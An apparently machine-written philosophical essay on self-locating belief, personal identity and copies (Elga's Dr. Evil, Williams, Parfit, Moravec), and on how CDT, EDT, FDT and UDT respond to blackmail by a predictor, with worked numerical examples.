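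As in Asha's case, a much lower credence can be enough. If T is 100 and L is 10, he should surrender as long as his credence in being Dup is above 1 in 11.

Elga discusses what Dr. Evil should believe and doesn't choose between decision theories. The calculation above follows CDT. If Dr. Evil follows TDT, he also considers that Dup reasons exactly as he does, so both surrender or both refuse. This changes nothing if he wants only to enjoy his own triumph, since Dup has no triumph to lose. But if he wants the Earth destroyed whichever man he is, he loses L by surrendering in either case, because if he is Dup and surrenders, the real Dr. Evil surrenders too. He compares L with 0.5 × T and surrenders only if the torture is more than twice as bad as losing the plan. With T at 15 and L at 10, he surrenders under CDT and refuses under TDT, so TDT makes him harder to threaten in this version.

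### Whether the proof is circular

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept that whoever wakes in COMA should have the credence in heads given by the bottom line. They deny that Elga has shown it to be 10 per cent. Before Al slept, he was sure who he was. When he wakes, he isn't, and he knows that his identity is perfectly correlated with the toss. His credence in heads therefore depends on how probable he thought it was that he was Al in the version where both men wake. If that credence is a, the ordinary rules of probability give

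```
P(heads in COMA) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))
```

The result is 10 per cent if a is one half and 50 per cent if a is 0.9. It is 10 per cent only if Al started with one half, and that starting value is what Elga set out to prove.

Elga replied to them by email that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the bottom line as a premise that is appealing without further argument. They agree, but don't find the premise appealing. The algebra supports them, because Al can start with any credence in being Al and remain consistent. The rules of probability alone therefore can't establish Elga's claim that waking is no evidence about the coin.

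Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs*, defends Elga's principle by arguing that a person should not change her credences about the world when she gains or loses only beliefs about her own position, if she was certain all along that this would happen. Sebens and Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), reach Elga's verdict about Dr. Evil from a different principle, that a person's credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of the environment.

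The charge of circularity does not change what Dr. Evil should do. Azhar and colleagues think it reasonable to adopt indifference when there is no reason to favour either possibility, and agree that he should surrender if his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans.

### Refusing to put a number on it

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also rejects the reasoning about COMA, but he thinks Al shouldn't have a precise credence. He distinguishes risk, where there is good reason to assign a particular probability (as with the spin of a fair roulette wheel), from uncertainty, where there isn't (as with whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century).

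Someone can lose a precise probability for an event by learning that it is linked to another event whose probability they don't know. In Weatherson's example, Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first she gives the die a 1 in 6 chance of having landed on two. Then she hears Mack celebrating, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Since she has no idea how likely horse two was to win, she no longer has a precise probability that the die landed on two. Weatherson thinks Al's 10 per cent probability for heads becomes imprecise in the same way once waking links the coin to his identity.

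Weatherson would represent Al's state of mind with a range of probabilities. Al can still treat the two possibilities alike by giving both the range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. What Dr. Evil should do depends on the width of the range. With T at 100 and L at 10, surrender is better at every credence from 0.2 to 0.8. In the range from 0 to 1, surrender is better at some credences and refusal at others, so he needs a further rule. If he minimises his largest expected loss, he surrenders, because that loss is 10 for surrender and 100 for refusal. If he allows himself any act that some credence in the range supports, he may refuse.

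Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, objects that any range of credences narrower than the widest is arbitrary. He also points out a strange consequence of precise but unequal credences. Suppose that one of two people will soon be tortured, and each is confident of being the safe one. Each must then think that the other, who has exactly the same evidence, is probably wrong. With equal credences, both agree that either is equally likely to be the victim. This is a good argument against a Dr. Evil who is sure he is on the moon just because he would like to be, but it doesn't count against Weatherson's ranges, which are the same for both men.

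### Evidence that only Dr. Evil has

Weatherson also notes that some philosophers think two people can have different evidence even when everything seems the same to them. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence is what she knows. Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon, but Dup doesn't, because his belief that he is there is false. If so, Dr. Evil's evidence rules out that he is Dup, and he should refuse. Dup can't tell that he lacks this evidence, however, and may refuse with equal confidence. Weatherson doesn't present this objection as a refutation, because Elga would reject the theory of evidence behind it.

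Builes responds by restricting the principle to centred worlds compatible with a person's evidence, while leaving open what counts as evidence. This version is easier to accept, but it no longer implies that Dr. Evil should surrender. A follower of Williamson can accept it and still advise him to launch the bomb.

Adlam (2024) makes a more radical objection in *Against Self-Location*. When a woman wakes without a clock and wonders what time it is, processes in her body determined when she woke, and her credences should reflect them. But no process placed anyone in Dr. Evil's position rather than Dup's. Both men exist, and there is no further physical fact for a credence to reflect. Adlam concludes that any credences are rational as long as they obey the rules of probability. She allows that the coin can fix a rational credence in COMA, where only one man wakes, but denies that Al can infer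 anything from this about the case where both wake.

In Adlam's view, such credences serve in practice as a "caring measure" of how much a person values what happens to each of the individuals she might be. If Adlam is right, Dr. Evil may rationally either surrender or refuse. His certainty that he isn't Dup would express the same indifference to duplicates that he felt before the letter came, and self-locating uncertainty would no longer be a separate reason to fear the threat.

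Her examples mostly concern bets, where one can easily disregard some of the possible winners. She suggests, for instance, that people needn't care about winnings that go to a Boltzmann brain, a chance arrangement of matter that has a person's experiences for a moment and then vanishes. Dup, however, will last long enough for the PDF to torture him, and he won't suffer any less if he has decided that Dup doesn't count. That gives a selfish man some reason to take seriously the possibility that he is Dup, but it doesn't show that his credence should be one half.

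### Infinitely many duplicates

Some difficulties with indifference arise only when there could be infinitely many duplicates. If Morgan has infinitely many, each with a serial number, and she gives every number equal credence, she must give each a probability of zero, although she is certain to have one of them. Weatherson takes this as evidence against the principle, because it violates the usual rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities, even infinitely many, add up to the probability that one of them is true. Builes would rather give up the rule, but he also offers a version of the principle restricted to finite cases.

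That restriction doesn't remove another of Weatherson's puzzles. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he sets Odysseus aside, makes two duplicates of him and rolls again, torturing both on a six or making two duplicates of each, and so on. Any Odysseus waiting for a roll has a 1 in 6 chance of being tortured on it. But if the process ends with one Odysseus, he is tortured. If it ends with three, two are tortured, and if it ends with seven, four are. More than half are always tortured, so an Odysseus who considers himself equally likely to be any of them should give his own torture a probability above one half. The process almost certainly ends, so every total with a positive probability is finite. Neither puzzle affects Dr. Evil's own decision, since the PDF has made exactly one duplicate.

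### The competition in creating brains

Elga was uneasy about his conclusion for another reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing brains in vats in his battlestation, all in the same mental state as him, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. When the PDF's letter arrived, he would think he was probably one of those brains and would refuse to surrender. The PDF could respond by making more brains and threatening to torture them for refusing.

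Suppose again that torture is 100 units bad and losing the plan is 10. Dr. Evil thinks he is equally likely to be any of the individuals, including the original.

| Copies the PDF will torture for refusing | Brains Dr. Evil will torture for surrendering | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from surrendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90.8 | 9.1 |
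| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1 | 90.9 |

The best choice switches each time the other side takes the lead in copies. Because the torture is worse than losing the plan, the PDF needs only one more copy than Dr. Evil, and Dr. Evil needs only a tie. Elga was uncomfortable with the idea that the Earth's fate could depend on such a "brain race".

Elga argues that Dr. Evil's memory of building the brains is evidence that they exist, but not that he is their builder, because each brain has the same memory. Weatherson found a more technical problem with the original wording of the indifference principle, which compares centred worlds one pair at a time. Suppose Dr. Evil hears of a new element but not its exact half-life. There are then uncountably many possible worlds, one for each value, and he gives each a credence of zero. The two centred worlds in every similar pair therefore get equal credence, as the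 principle requires, even if he is certain that he is on the moon. Weatherson fixes this by applying indifference directly to "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup", and thinks Elga should accept the change.

The race would also have victims. If the PDF has 1,000 copies and Dr. Evil has 100, everyone reasons alike and surrenders, and Dr. Evil's 100 brains are then tortured, as he arranged. He cares nothing for duplicates, but the PDF, which presumably does care about people, must be prepared to torture 1,000 of them.

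### A threatener who never lies

If Dr. Evil refuses, Dup presumably refuses too, and the PDF must then decide whether to torture Dup. Torturing him won't stop the bomb, so an organisation that wanted only to save the Earth would gain nothing by it, and a target who realised this might doubt the threat. Elga rules out this doubt by stipulating that the PDF's messages are always true and that Dr. Evil knows it. The same stipulation guarantees that Dup exists, whereas an ordinary threatener could send the letter without duplicating anyone. Elga also has Dr. Evil decide only after he has read the letter, so the case doesn't address whether the PDF would have written to a man with a policy of ignoring such threats.

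## Personal identity, exact copies and the fear of future torture

Dr. Evil had something to fear because he couldn't tell whether he was Dup. Asha's position is different if Boris makes his copy only after she has decided. Suppose he can now reach her and has a machine that records the complete state of a brain. He tells her that unless she starts the monument by midnight, he will scan her while she sleeps, run the recording as a simulation and torture it. The simulation doesn't exist yet when she decides, so she knows she isn't it. Refusing would cause the torture in the ordinary way, so she doesn't need TDT to see that her choice matters. If she cares only about herself, she needs to know whether the pain would be hers.

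### Two descriptions of one operation

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the philosopher Bernard Williams used the prospect of torture to test what people believe about personal identity. He imagines a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two men, A and B, so that each body ends up with the other man's memories and character. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting men $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, selfishly, which man should get which.

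Suppose A asks for the money to go to the man in B's body, and B asks for it to go to the man in A's body. If the experimenter tortures the man in B's body, the victim will complain that he chose the opposite to keep the pain away from himself. The man in A's body will be pleased, because he remembers choosing this outcome. It seems natural to conclude that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A was right to fear for the body that used to be B's.

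Williams then tells the story again. Someone who has A in his power says that he will torture A tomorrow. He adds that by then A will have forgotten this warning and the rest of his life, and will have different apparent memories, which will match the life of another living man because they will come from that man's brain. None of this gives A a reason to calm down, since people can lose their memories in an accident, or go mad, and still be in pain. This is one side of the same operation, yet now A seems right to fear for his present body.

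Williams argues that physical pain hardly depends on character or belief, so no change in A's memories can make tomorrow's torture less nasty for him. Some fears do depend on a person's psychology. For example, a man who is afraid of heights needn't dread a mountain top if he will have lost his phobia before he gets there.

A defender of the first description will say that the second leaves out the most important fact, which is that A will be in B's body. Williams replies with a series of operations, each of which ends with the torture of the man in A's body:

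1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He acquires invented memories.
4. The memories and character fit a real man, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B stays as he was.
6. B's brain receives A's memories and character in return.

A has reason to fear the first operation. If he still has reason to fear the fifth, he should fear the sixth too, because the only difference is in what happens to B. Anyone who thinks that A escapes in the sixth must hold that the man in A's body isn't A. But that man is exactly the same in the fifth operation, where nobody else has a better claim to be A. On this view, A must therefore have ceased to exist by the fifth operation, and it is hard to say at which earlier step he could have disappeared.

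Williams thinks it doesn't help A to call the middle of the series a borderline case. If A hears that one of five people will be hurt, he can fear that it will be him, because it either will be or won't. But if the concept of a person leaves it undecidable whether the victim is A, he has nothing to imagine, since he can't anticipate a pain that is partly his. Williams thinks settling the question by convention would be even worse. Lawyers can decide who owns a piece of property after a strange series of events, but a decision about what to call someone can't give A a reason to stop being afraid.

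Williams ends up unsure what A ought to choose. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, notes that, in Williams's two stories, imagining the case from A's point of view supports the theory that a person goes where his body goes, while imagining it from outside supports the theory that he goes where his psychology goes.

Boris's plan resembles the fifth operation, with Asha in B's place. B gets up the next morning unchanged, while somebody else has his memories and is in pain. Williams considers only A's fears, but he takes it as certain that the victim and B are different people. If personal identity depends on the body, Asha may pity the simulation but has no reason to fear for herself. Boris can frighten a selfish Asha in this way only if sharing her psychology is enough to make the simulation Asha.

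### Parfit's teletransporter

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known defence of the psychological view of personal identity. Its narrator travels to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The man on Mars remembers pressing the button and has the cut from that morning's shave. People disagree about whether the narrator has made a fast trip to Mars or died on Earth.

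In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a new scanner records the narrator without destroying him. He talks by video to his replica on Mars, and learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. When the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing, so they seem to be two people.

Parfit distinguishes being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and a white ball painted red is still the same ball. The replica is exactly like the traveller, but that doesn't settle whether he is the same man.

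To explain what makes someone the same person over time, Parfit starts with direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. An earlier and a later person are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connection. A woman of sixty may remember very little of being six, but each day of her life is strongly connected to the next. On the psychological theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it hasn't branched into two people.

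Parfit's main argument concerns cases where psychological continuity branches. He imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into the body of one of his identical brothers, whose own brains are beyond repair. He assumes that either half alone could support his whole mental life. If only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived. If both succeed, he can't be just one of the two men, because nothing favours one over the other. Nor can he easily be both, since they could play tennis against each other without knowing who was across the net. So he is neither. But his relation to each man is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed, so Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"

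Parfit answers that division is about as good as ordinary survival, even though neither resulting man is Parfit. He argues that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever its cause, which he calls Relation R. Personal identity usually accompanies Relation R, and people mistake identity for what they care about.

If Parfit is right, Asha could still have a reason to be afraid even if she showed that the simulation won't be her. After tonight's scan, the simulation will have Relation R to her as she was when she went to sleep. If that relation makes a good future worth having, it should also give her a reason to fear a terrible one.

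Parfit also replies to Williams's series. He imagines surgeons replacing a man's cells, a few more in each case, with cells that make him more like the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. In the first case nothing happens to him. In the last, the surgeons destroy him and build a replica of Garbo, who clearly isn't him. His fear for his own future therefore can't extend to every case, yet it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells somewhere in the middle makes the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" is empty, because once the man knows how far his body and mind will continue, he has nothing further to find out.

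This explains why Williams couldn't find a borderline, but it leaves A as baffled as before. Parfit admits that if someone will be in agony tomorrow, it is hard to believe that whether he himself will feel it could be an empty question. He expects he would still be nervous in the teletransporter, as people are afraid at a high window even when they know they can't fall.

### A person as a pattern

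Parfit's replicas are made of flesh. To apply his reasoning to a copy on Boris's computer, Asha must also believe that a mind can run on different machinery. The roboticist Hans Moravec combines the two ideas in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) and again in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He defines a person as the pattern and the process going on in her head and body. If the process continues, so does she, and "the rest is mere jelly". He calls this pattern identity and contrasts it with body identity, the view that a person is the particular matter she is made of.

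Pattern identity goes further than functionalism. A functionalist can accept that a simulation of Asha would have experiences and still think those experiences would be somebody else's.

Moravec tries to make the further step easier to accept by describing an operation that replaces a brain little by little. A robot surgeon studies a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that behaves as they do, and gives the conscious patient a button that switches between the neurons and the program. When she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent and moves on to the next clump. By the end, her mind runs on a computer, and she hasn't lost her train of thought. Moravec then argues that scanning the whole brain at once would have the same result, and that people who think the scan produces only a copy are too attached to the original brain.

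The philosopher David Chalmers was more cautious in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If a scan leaves the original person unharmed, it seems obvious that the new being is someone else, and it is hard to see how destroying the original could change that. This suggests that nobody can survive as a scanned copy. But replacing a brain one small part at a time seems to preserve the person at every step, which suggests that people can survive in a computer. Chalmers didn't claim to know which argument is wrong, though he said he would be happy to move to a computer gradually. Boris will leave Asha's brain intact, which makes it hardest to believe that the simulation is her.

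The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects pattern identity in *Artificial You* (2019). She argues that two beings can have the same pattern, so having Asha's pattern can't be enough to be Asha. She also argues that people, like other physical objects, follow a continuous path through space, while an uploaded mind would have to jump from a skull to a computer, possibly far away. A pattern theorist will reply that patterns can jump like this, as a piece of music can, but this assumes that people are the same kind of thing as a piece of music, which Schneider denies.

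### Two copies of one person

Her first point is a version of the standard objection. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other. Suppose Boris runs two simulations from one scan:

```
simulation 1 = Asha
simulation 2 = Asha
therefore  simulation 1 = simulation 2
```

But Boris can torture one simulation and leave the other in peace, so they are two beings. At least one of the first two lines must be false, and since the simulations start out exactly alike, there is no reason to reject only one. Perry (1972) credits the argument to a 1950s paper by Williams and finds a hint of it in a 1951 article by Antony Flew.

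Parfit's psychological theory avoids the contradiction by requiring that continuity not branch, so neither simulation is Asha. Under Robert Nozick's more flexible rule, a later person is Asha if they continue her closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. After Boris's scan, the woman in Asha's bed has her body and her mind, while the simulation has only her mind, so the woman in bed is Asha. If the scan destroyed Asha's brain, the simulation might be her closest continuer. A selfish person would then find Boris's threat more frightening if he also promised to kill her.

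Williams had already objected to rules of this kind. If A would have been afraid for a certain man's future, it seems mad to tell A not to worry because somebody else now has a better claim to be called A, even though that claim may be a good reason to give the other person the name. The objection is strongest against someone who thinks that identity is all that matters. Parfit would agree that a second person's existence shouldn't affect A's fear so much, and he takes this as evidence that the fear shouldn't depend on identity.

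David Lewis kept the view that identity matters in survival, but gave up the assumption that there was only one person before the scan. On his theory, a person is a whole series of stages, and two people can share some of them, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. One person consists of Asha's life up to the scan and the life of the woman in bed. The other consists of the same life up to the scan and the life of the simulation. According to Parfit, Lewis would still count one person before the scan, because he counts people as one at a given time if they have shared all their stages up to then.

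Asha would then be two people who don't yet differ, C1 and C2, and Boris has threatened only C2, who will be simulated. Parfit asks whether C1's present stage is mentally continuous with C2's future one. It seems to be, because the two share a single mind before the scan. But the simulation's life is not part of C1, so C1 has nothing to fear if identity is what matters, and as much to fear as C2 if mental continuity is. These answers conflict, although Lewis wanted them to agree.

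One can also accept that all the copies are Asha by treating a person as a type. In one sense, the word "the" is a single word with many instances on this page. Williams suggested the idea for a case where a machine makes many replicas of a woman called Mary Smith, though he thought loving a type would be very unlike loving a person. Moravec similarly compares a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it, and it survives as long as one copy remains. But he adds that a person is also a process, so two active copies soon have different thoughts and eventually become different people.

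### Before the scan and after it

Moravec's last remark makes the date of the scan important. The table compares two versions of the threat. In one, Boris will scan Asha, without harming her, after she decides. In the other, he scanned her five years ago and has been running the simulation ever since.

| View | Is the pain in her future if he scans her tonight? | If he scanned her five years ago? |
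|---|---|---|
| A person is her body | No | No |
| Pattern identity | Yes | No, the simulation is someone else by now |
| Relation R is what matters | It isn't strictly hers, but she has similar reason to fear it | Hardly |
| Nozick's closest continuer | No, because the original survives | No |
| Lewis's shared stages | It is in the future of one of the two people she now is | No |
| A person is a type | Yes | Yes, if the simulation is still of the same type |

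Before the scan, a believer in pattern identity expects to become both the woman who wakes in bed and the simulation that wakes in Boris's machine, though she can't expect to feel both lives together, since nobody will. In *The Tale Parfit Tells*, Read (2015) uses Christopher Priest's novel *The Prestige* and its film version to dispute the moral of the Branch-Line Case. In the film, a magician duplicates himself on stage every night, and one of the two men drowns in a tank while the other takes the applause. He is frightened each time. Parfit could say that the magician shouldn't regard this as death, because someone with his whole mind walks away. But the man who drowns also has his whole mind. One surviving copy may be enough for the magician to survive, but it doesn't lessen the other's pain, so he can accept Parfit's theory and still dread the tank.

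Asha could treat the two futures like a coin toss and count the torture as a loss of 50, half of its 100 units. In Dr. Evil's calculation, the half was a probability, because he was already one of two men and didn't know which. Asha knows who she is, and if Parfit is right, there is no further fact about which successor she will "really" be. Her half is the share of her concern that she gives the simulation. She would lose only 1 unit by building the monument, so she should build it if she gives the simulation's pain more than a hundredth of the weight of her own.

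The same arithmetic applies if Asha can't decide which theory is true. Suppose she gives pattern identity a 5 per cent chance and bodily identity the rest. If she treats this like any other uncertainty, the threat counts as a loss of 5, and she builds. Williams's point about undecidable cases is a reason to hesitate. If "Will it be me?" has no answer, her 5 per cent can't be the chance that the answer is yes, as it would be if one person in twenty were going to be hurt and she didn't know whether she was that person. She can still be unsure how much to care, but then she is choosing a weight, as she did when she counted the simulation as somebody else.

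If the simulation has been running for five years, Asha will find it much harder to fear its pain as her own. She and the simulation share a past, but no chain of memories and intentions runs from her present to its future. It won't remember receiving the threat or anything else she has done since the scan. Parfit says that once his replica exists, it makes a real difference whether he or the replica will feel a certain pain. Moravec says that someone who kills one of two copies after they have lived apart for a year has murdered a unique human being. Both would say that Boris is threatening another person. Asha's choice may still settle what happens to this person, either because Boris is watching her or because she and the simulation reason alike, but she can't expect to feel the pain herself.

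The argument from timing is therefore sound for copies that split off long ago, but weaker for recent ones. Suppose Boris scanned Asha last night, stored the recording, and makes his threat this morning. The simulation will continue Asha's mental life from last night. Strictly, it won't continue from her mental life now, so she might feel safe.

Parfit has an example that makes this hard to accept. Some sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour but erase their memory of the second half of that hour. A man who took one nearly an hour ago is in the same position as Asha this morning. The man who wakes up tomorrow will continue from his state of mind half an hour ago and won't remember what he is thinking now. If he now hears that someone will torture him in the morning, he will be afraid, and it would be strange to tell him that he is safe because he took the pill.

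Someone who thinks identity depends on the body can say that the man with the pill should be afraid because his brain will be the same. A pattern theorist can't give that reason. To her, waking up without yesterday evening's memories is much the same as being started from a recording made yesterday afternoon, so if the man should be afraid, so should Asha. Asha could reply that her case is different because the original will live on with all her memories, while the man has no other future. But that makes her fear depend on whether a better candidate exists, as Nozick's rule does, and Williams's objection to that rule applies here too.

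Parfit and Moravec both treat this as a matter of degree. Parfit thinks it makes little difference if a replica split off ten minutes ago, but a great deal if it split off forty years ago. Moravec says a recent backup would comfort someone in danger, since most of her would survive her death. By the same reasoning, if Boris tortures a recent backup, he tortures most of her. So for a pattern theorist, last night's recording is nearly as good a threat as tonight's scan. A five-year-old recording that Boris has never run is an intermediate case, like a future with severe amnesia.

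The type view seems to remove the problem of timing. If Asha is a type, Boris will torture Asha whenever he tortures an instance of her, regardless of when he made it. But Parfit points out that a type, in the usual sense, is an abstract thing like the number nine, and can't love anyone. For the same reason, it can't be in pain. Only instances suffer, and the woman reading Boris's message is just one of them. She can truly say that an Asha will suffer without having any reason to expect to suffer herself.

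It is also unclear how long a simulation stays an instance of the type. If every instance must be in the same mental state, a simulation stops being Asha once its experiences differ from hers, which happens no later than the start of the torture. If the type includes everyone who has developed from Asha, five-year-old simulations qualify, but so does a simulation that no longer resembles her. Neither version gives her a better reason to fear the torture than continuity does.

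The computation in TDT has many instances, as a type does. Asha can accept that she chooses for all of them without expecting to feel what each of them feels.

### Whether more copies mean more pain

Boris can make as many copies as his computer has room for. If he runs exactly the same simulation a thousand times, with the same thoughts in every run, it isn't obvious that there are a thousand experiences of torture. Moravec's comparison suggests that there might be only one, just as a thousand copies of a book contain only one message. Moravec also says that duplicating someone's state for zero time doesn't make a new person.

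The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they had only one, torturing a man would add no suffering to the world when an exact duplicate was suffering in the same way elsewhere. In a universe so large that every possible experience occurs anyway, no torturer could add to the total. That is very hard to believe, because the victim's pain is as bad for him whether or not he has a duplicate.

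Bostrom also considered partly duplicated brains, and suggested that the number of identical experiences could be a fraction. The message comparison looks weaker beside these arguments. A second copy of a book teaches its reader nothing new, so it makes sense to count the message once. But pain matters because someone feels it, and switching off one of Boris's computers would not help the simulation running on the other.

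If Bostrom is right and Asha cares about the simulations as she would about strangers, a thousand copies give her a thousand times as much to care about. Her fear for herself depends on how she combines the copies' losses. Suppose she hasn't been scanned yet, believes in pattern identity, and counts each torture as a loss of 100. If she averages over everyone she will become, including the unharmed woman in bed, her expected loss is 50 with one tortured copy and 99.9 with a thousand. If she adds up the losses instead, they come to 100 and 100,000. Nobody will experience the total, which gives a selfish person a reason to prefer the average, but Parfit's argument about division doesn't settle which she should use.

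If identical runs share one experience, the figures for a thousand copies are the same as those for one. Boris could get around this by painting the wall of each simulated cell a slightly different colour, so that each copy would have its own experience.

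## A blackmailer who predicts whether the target will pay

In the calculations about the monument, Boris had already made his threat, and Asha only had to decide how to respond. But Boris may not threaten her if he expects her to refuse. This is easiest to study in ordinary blackmail over money, where there is no question of whether she is a simulation.

In a case Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer (here named Victor) has information that incriminates both him and his target (here named Asha). He also has a program that will publish the information, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once he starts the program, only Asha can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. Victor predicts Asha perfectly. He starts the program, which also sends her a blackmail letter, only if he predicts that she would pay on receiving it.

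If the letter arrives and Asha follows either CDT or EDT, she pays, because the program is already running and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. Victor can predict this, so he knows it is safe to blackmail her.

If she follows FDT, she compares what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" or "refuse" on seeing the letter. If it returned "pay", Victor would predict payment and start the program, and she would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", he would predict refusal and leave the program off, and she would lose nothing. So she refuses, and because Victor predicts this, he never sends the letter. A CDT agent can also see the advantage of refusing predictably, and before Victor makes his prediction, she would pay for a way to bind herself to refuse.

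The threat is credible only because the program runs by itself. If Victor had to decide after a refusal whether to publish, he would lose $1,000,000 by publishing and gain nothing, so Asha could refuse and expect him not to publish.

### How accurate the prediction must be

Now suppose that Victor predicts correctly with probability q for both payers and refusers. He sends the letter with probability q if his target is a payer, and by mistake with probability 1 − q if his target is a refuser.

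```
Expected loss from a policy of paying:     q × $1,000
Expected loss from a policy of refusing:   (1 − q) × $1,000,000
```

Refusing is the better policy if (1 − q) × 1,000,000 is less than q × 1,000. This simplifies to 1,000,000 < 1,001,000 × q, so q must be above 1000/1001, or about 99.9001 per cent.

| Victor's accuracy | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
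| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99.95% | $999.50 | $500 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 |

Even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, paying is better by a dollar. The threshold is so high because the harm to a refuser from one mistake equals a thousand payments. If the demand is D and the harm is H, refusing is better when the accuracy q is above H/(H + D). If Victor demanded $500,000, refusing would be the better policy if he were right more than two-thirds of the time.

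Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly different model, in which the blackmailer always threatens payers and sometimes threatens refusers by mistake. If he makes this mistake with 0.09 per cent of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even if she is holding a letter that he sent by mistake. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011 per cent. This seems to be a slip for 0.11 per cent, since at 0.011 per cent refusing would cost only $110 on average.

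### When the threat is worth making

Publication would also cost Victor $1,000,000. If someone who gets the letter pays with probability r, Victor gains $1,000 × r and loses $1,000,000 × (1 − r) on average. He profits only if r is above 1000/1001, the same fraction as before, because he and Asha would lose the same amount from publication.

Suppose half of his possible targets would pay. Then someone he expects to pay will do so with probability q. If he is 99 per cent accurate, he loses $9,010 per letter on average, so he has no reason to send any. In such a population, any predictions accurate enough to make blackmail profitable are also accurate enough to make refusal the better policy. But if nearly everyone pays, he can profit without predicting anything, and the few who refuse suffer as a result.

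A blackmailer can be much less confident that the target will pay if the threat is cheap to carry out. If publishing cost Victor only $10, he would profit as long as more than 1 in 101 of his targets paid. Boris may be in this position, because once he has his machine, torturing a simulation may cost him little more than electricity.

### A blackmailer who ignores the prediction

Suppose instead that Victor commits to starting the program whatever he predicts. A payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses $1,000,000, so refusing is now a much worse policy than paying. An FDT agent who knows about the commitment will pay.

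Let a be the probability that Victor threatens someone who would pay, and b the probability that he threatens someone who would refuse. In all these versions, with these stakes, refusing is better only if a is more than 1,000 times b. If Victor is a perfect predictor who threatens only payers, a is 1 and b is 0. If he threatens everyone, both are 1, and a policy of refusing doesn't make the target any less likely to be threatened.

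FDT therefore recommends refusing blackmail when refusal makes the threat sufficiently less likely, but it has no general rule against giving in. Victor's commitment is also risky for him, because he loses money on average by threatening everyone if more than 1 in 1,001 of his targets refuse regardless.

### Choosing before or after the letter

Refusers get fewer letters, but an agent can treat this as a reason to refuse only if she still gives weight to the possibility of not getting one. If she updates on the letter before deciding, she rules out that possibility and compares paying $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. An agent who chooses a policy in advance still counts the cases in which Victor sends no letter.

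Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate this idea from the idea that an agent's choice settles what every instance of her computation does. In their example, a researcher threatens an artificial trading agent with a computer virus. The virus would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher predicts perfectly and is very averse to risk, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. (With imperfect predictions and these stakes, refusal would be the better policy at any accuracy above 60 per cent.)

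A CDT agent pays, but a version of CDT that chooses policies in advance refuses if its choice of policy causally affects the researcher's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein then change the case so that the researcher works from a stolen copy of the agent's original code. The agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. According to CDT, nothing the agent does now can affect how the stolen code behaves, so the agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse. If it expects the threat to come anyway, it would pay almost $50 million to avoid being rewritten, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

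To refuse in this second case, the agent must also treat the stolen code as running the same computation. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky's 2010 paper and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. UDT combines it with choosing a policy in advance. In one formal version, the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst (losing nothing, losing $100 million, losing $150 million) and looks for a proof that some policy leads to the best one. It refuses because it can prove that refusing leads to losing nothing. It can't prove the same about paying, since the researcher blackmails agents that pay.

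Soares and Fallenstein show this for UDT but don't work through the case for TDT. If R, the knowledge that TDT's formula takes as given, includes the letter, she pays. A defender of TDT could reply that the letter depends on her computation, through the blackmailer's prediction, so she should recalculate whether it arrived when she considers a different output. She would then refuse. This reply doesn't work in Dai's coin example, because the toss doesn't depend on her decision. It's unclear how to apply the formula when an observation conflicts with the output under consideration, so these results don't prove that a TDT agent refuses blackmail.

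### Whether a good policy makes a good choice

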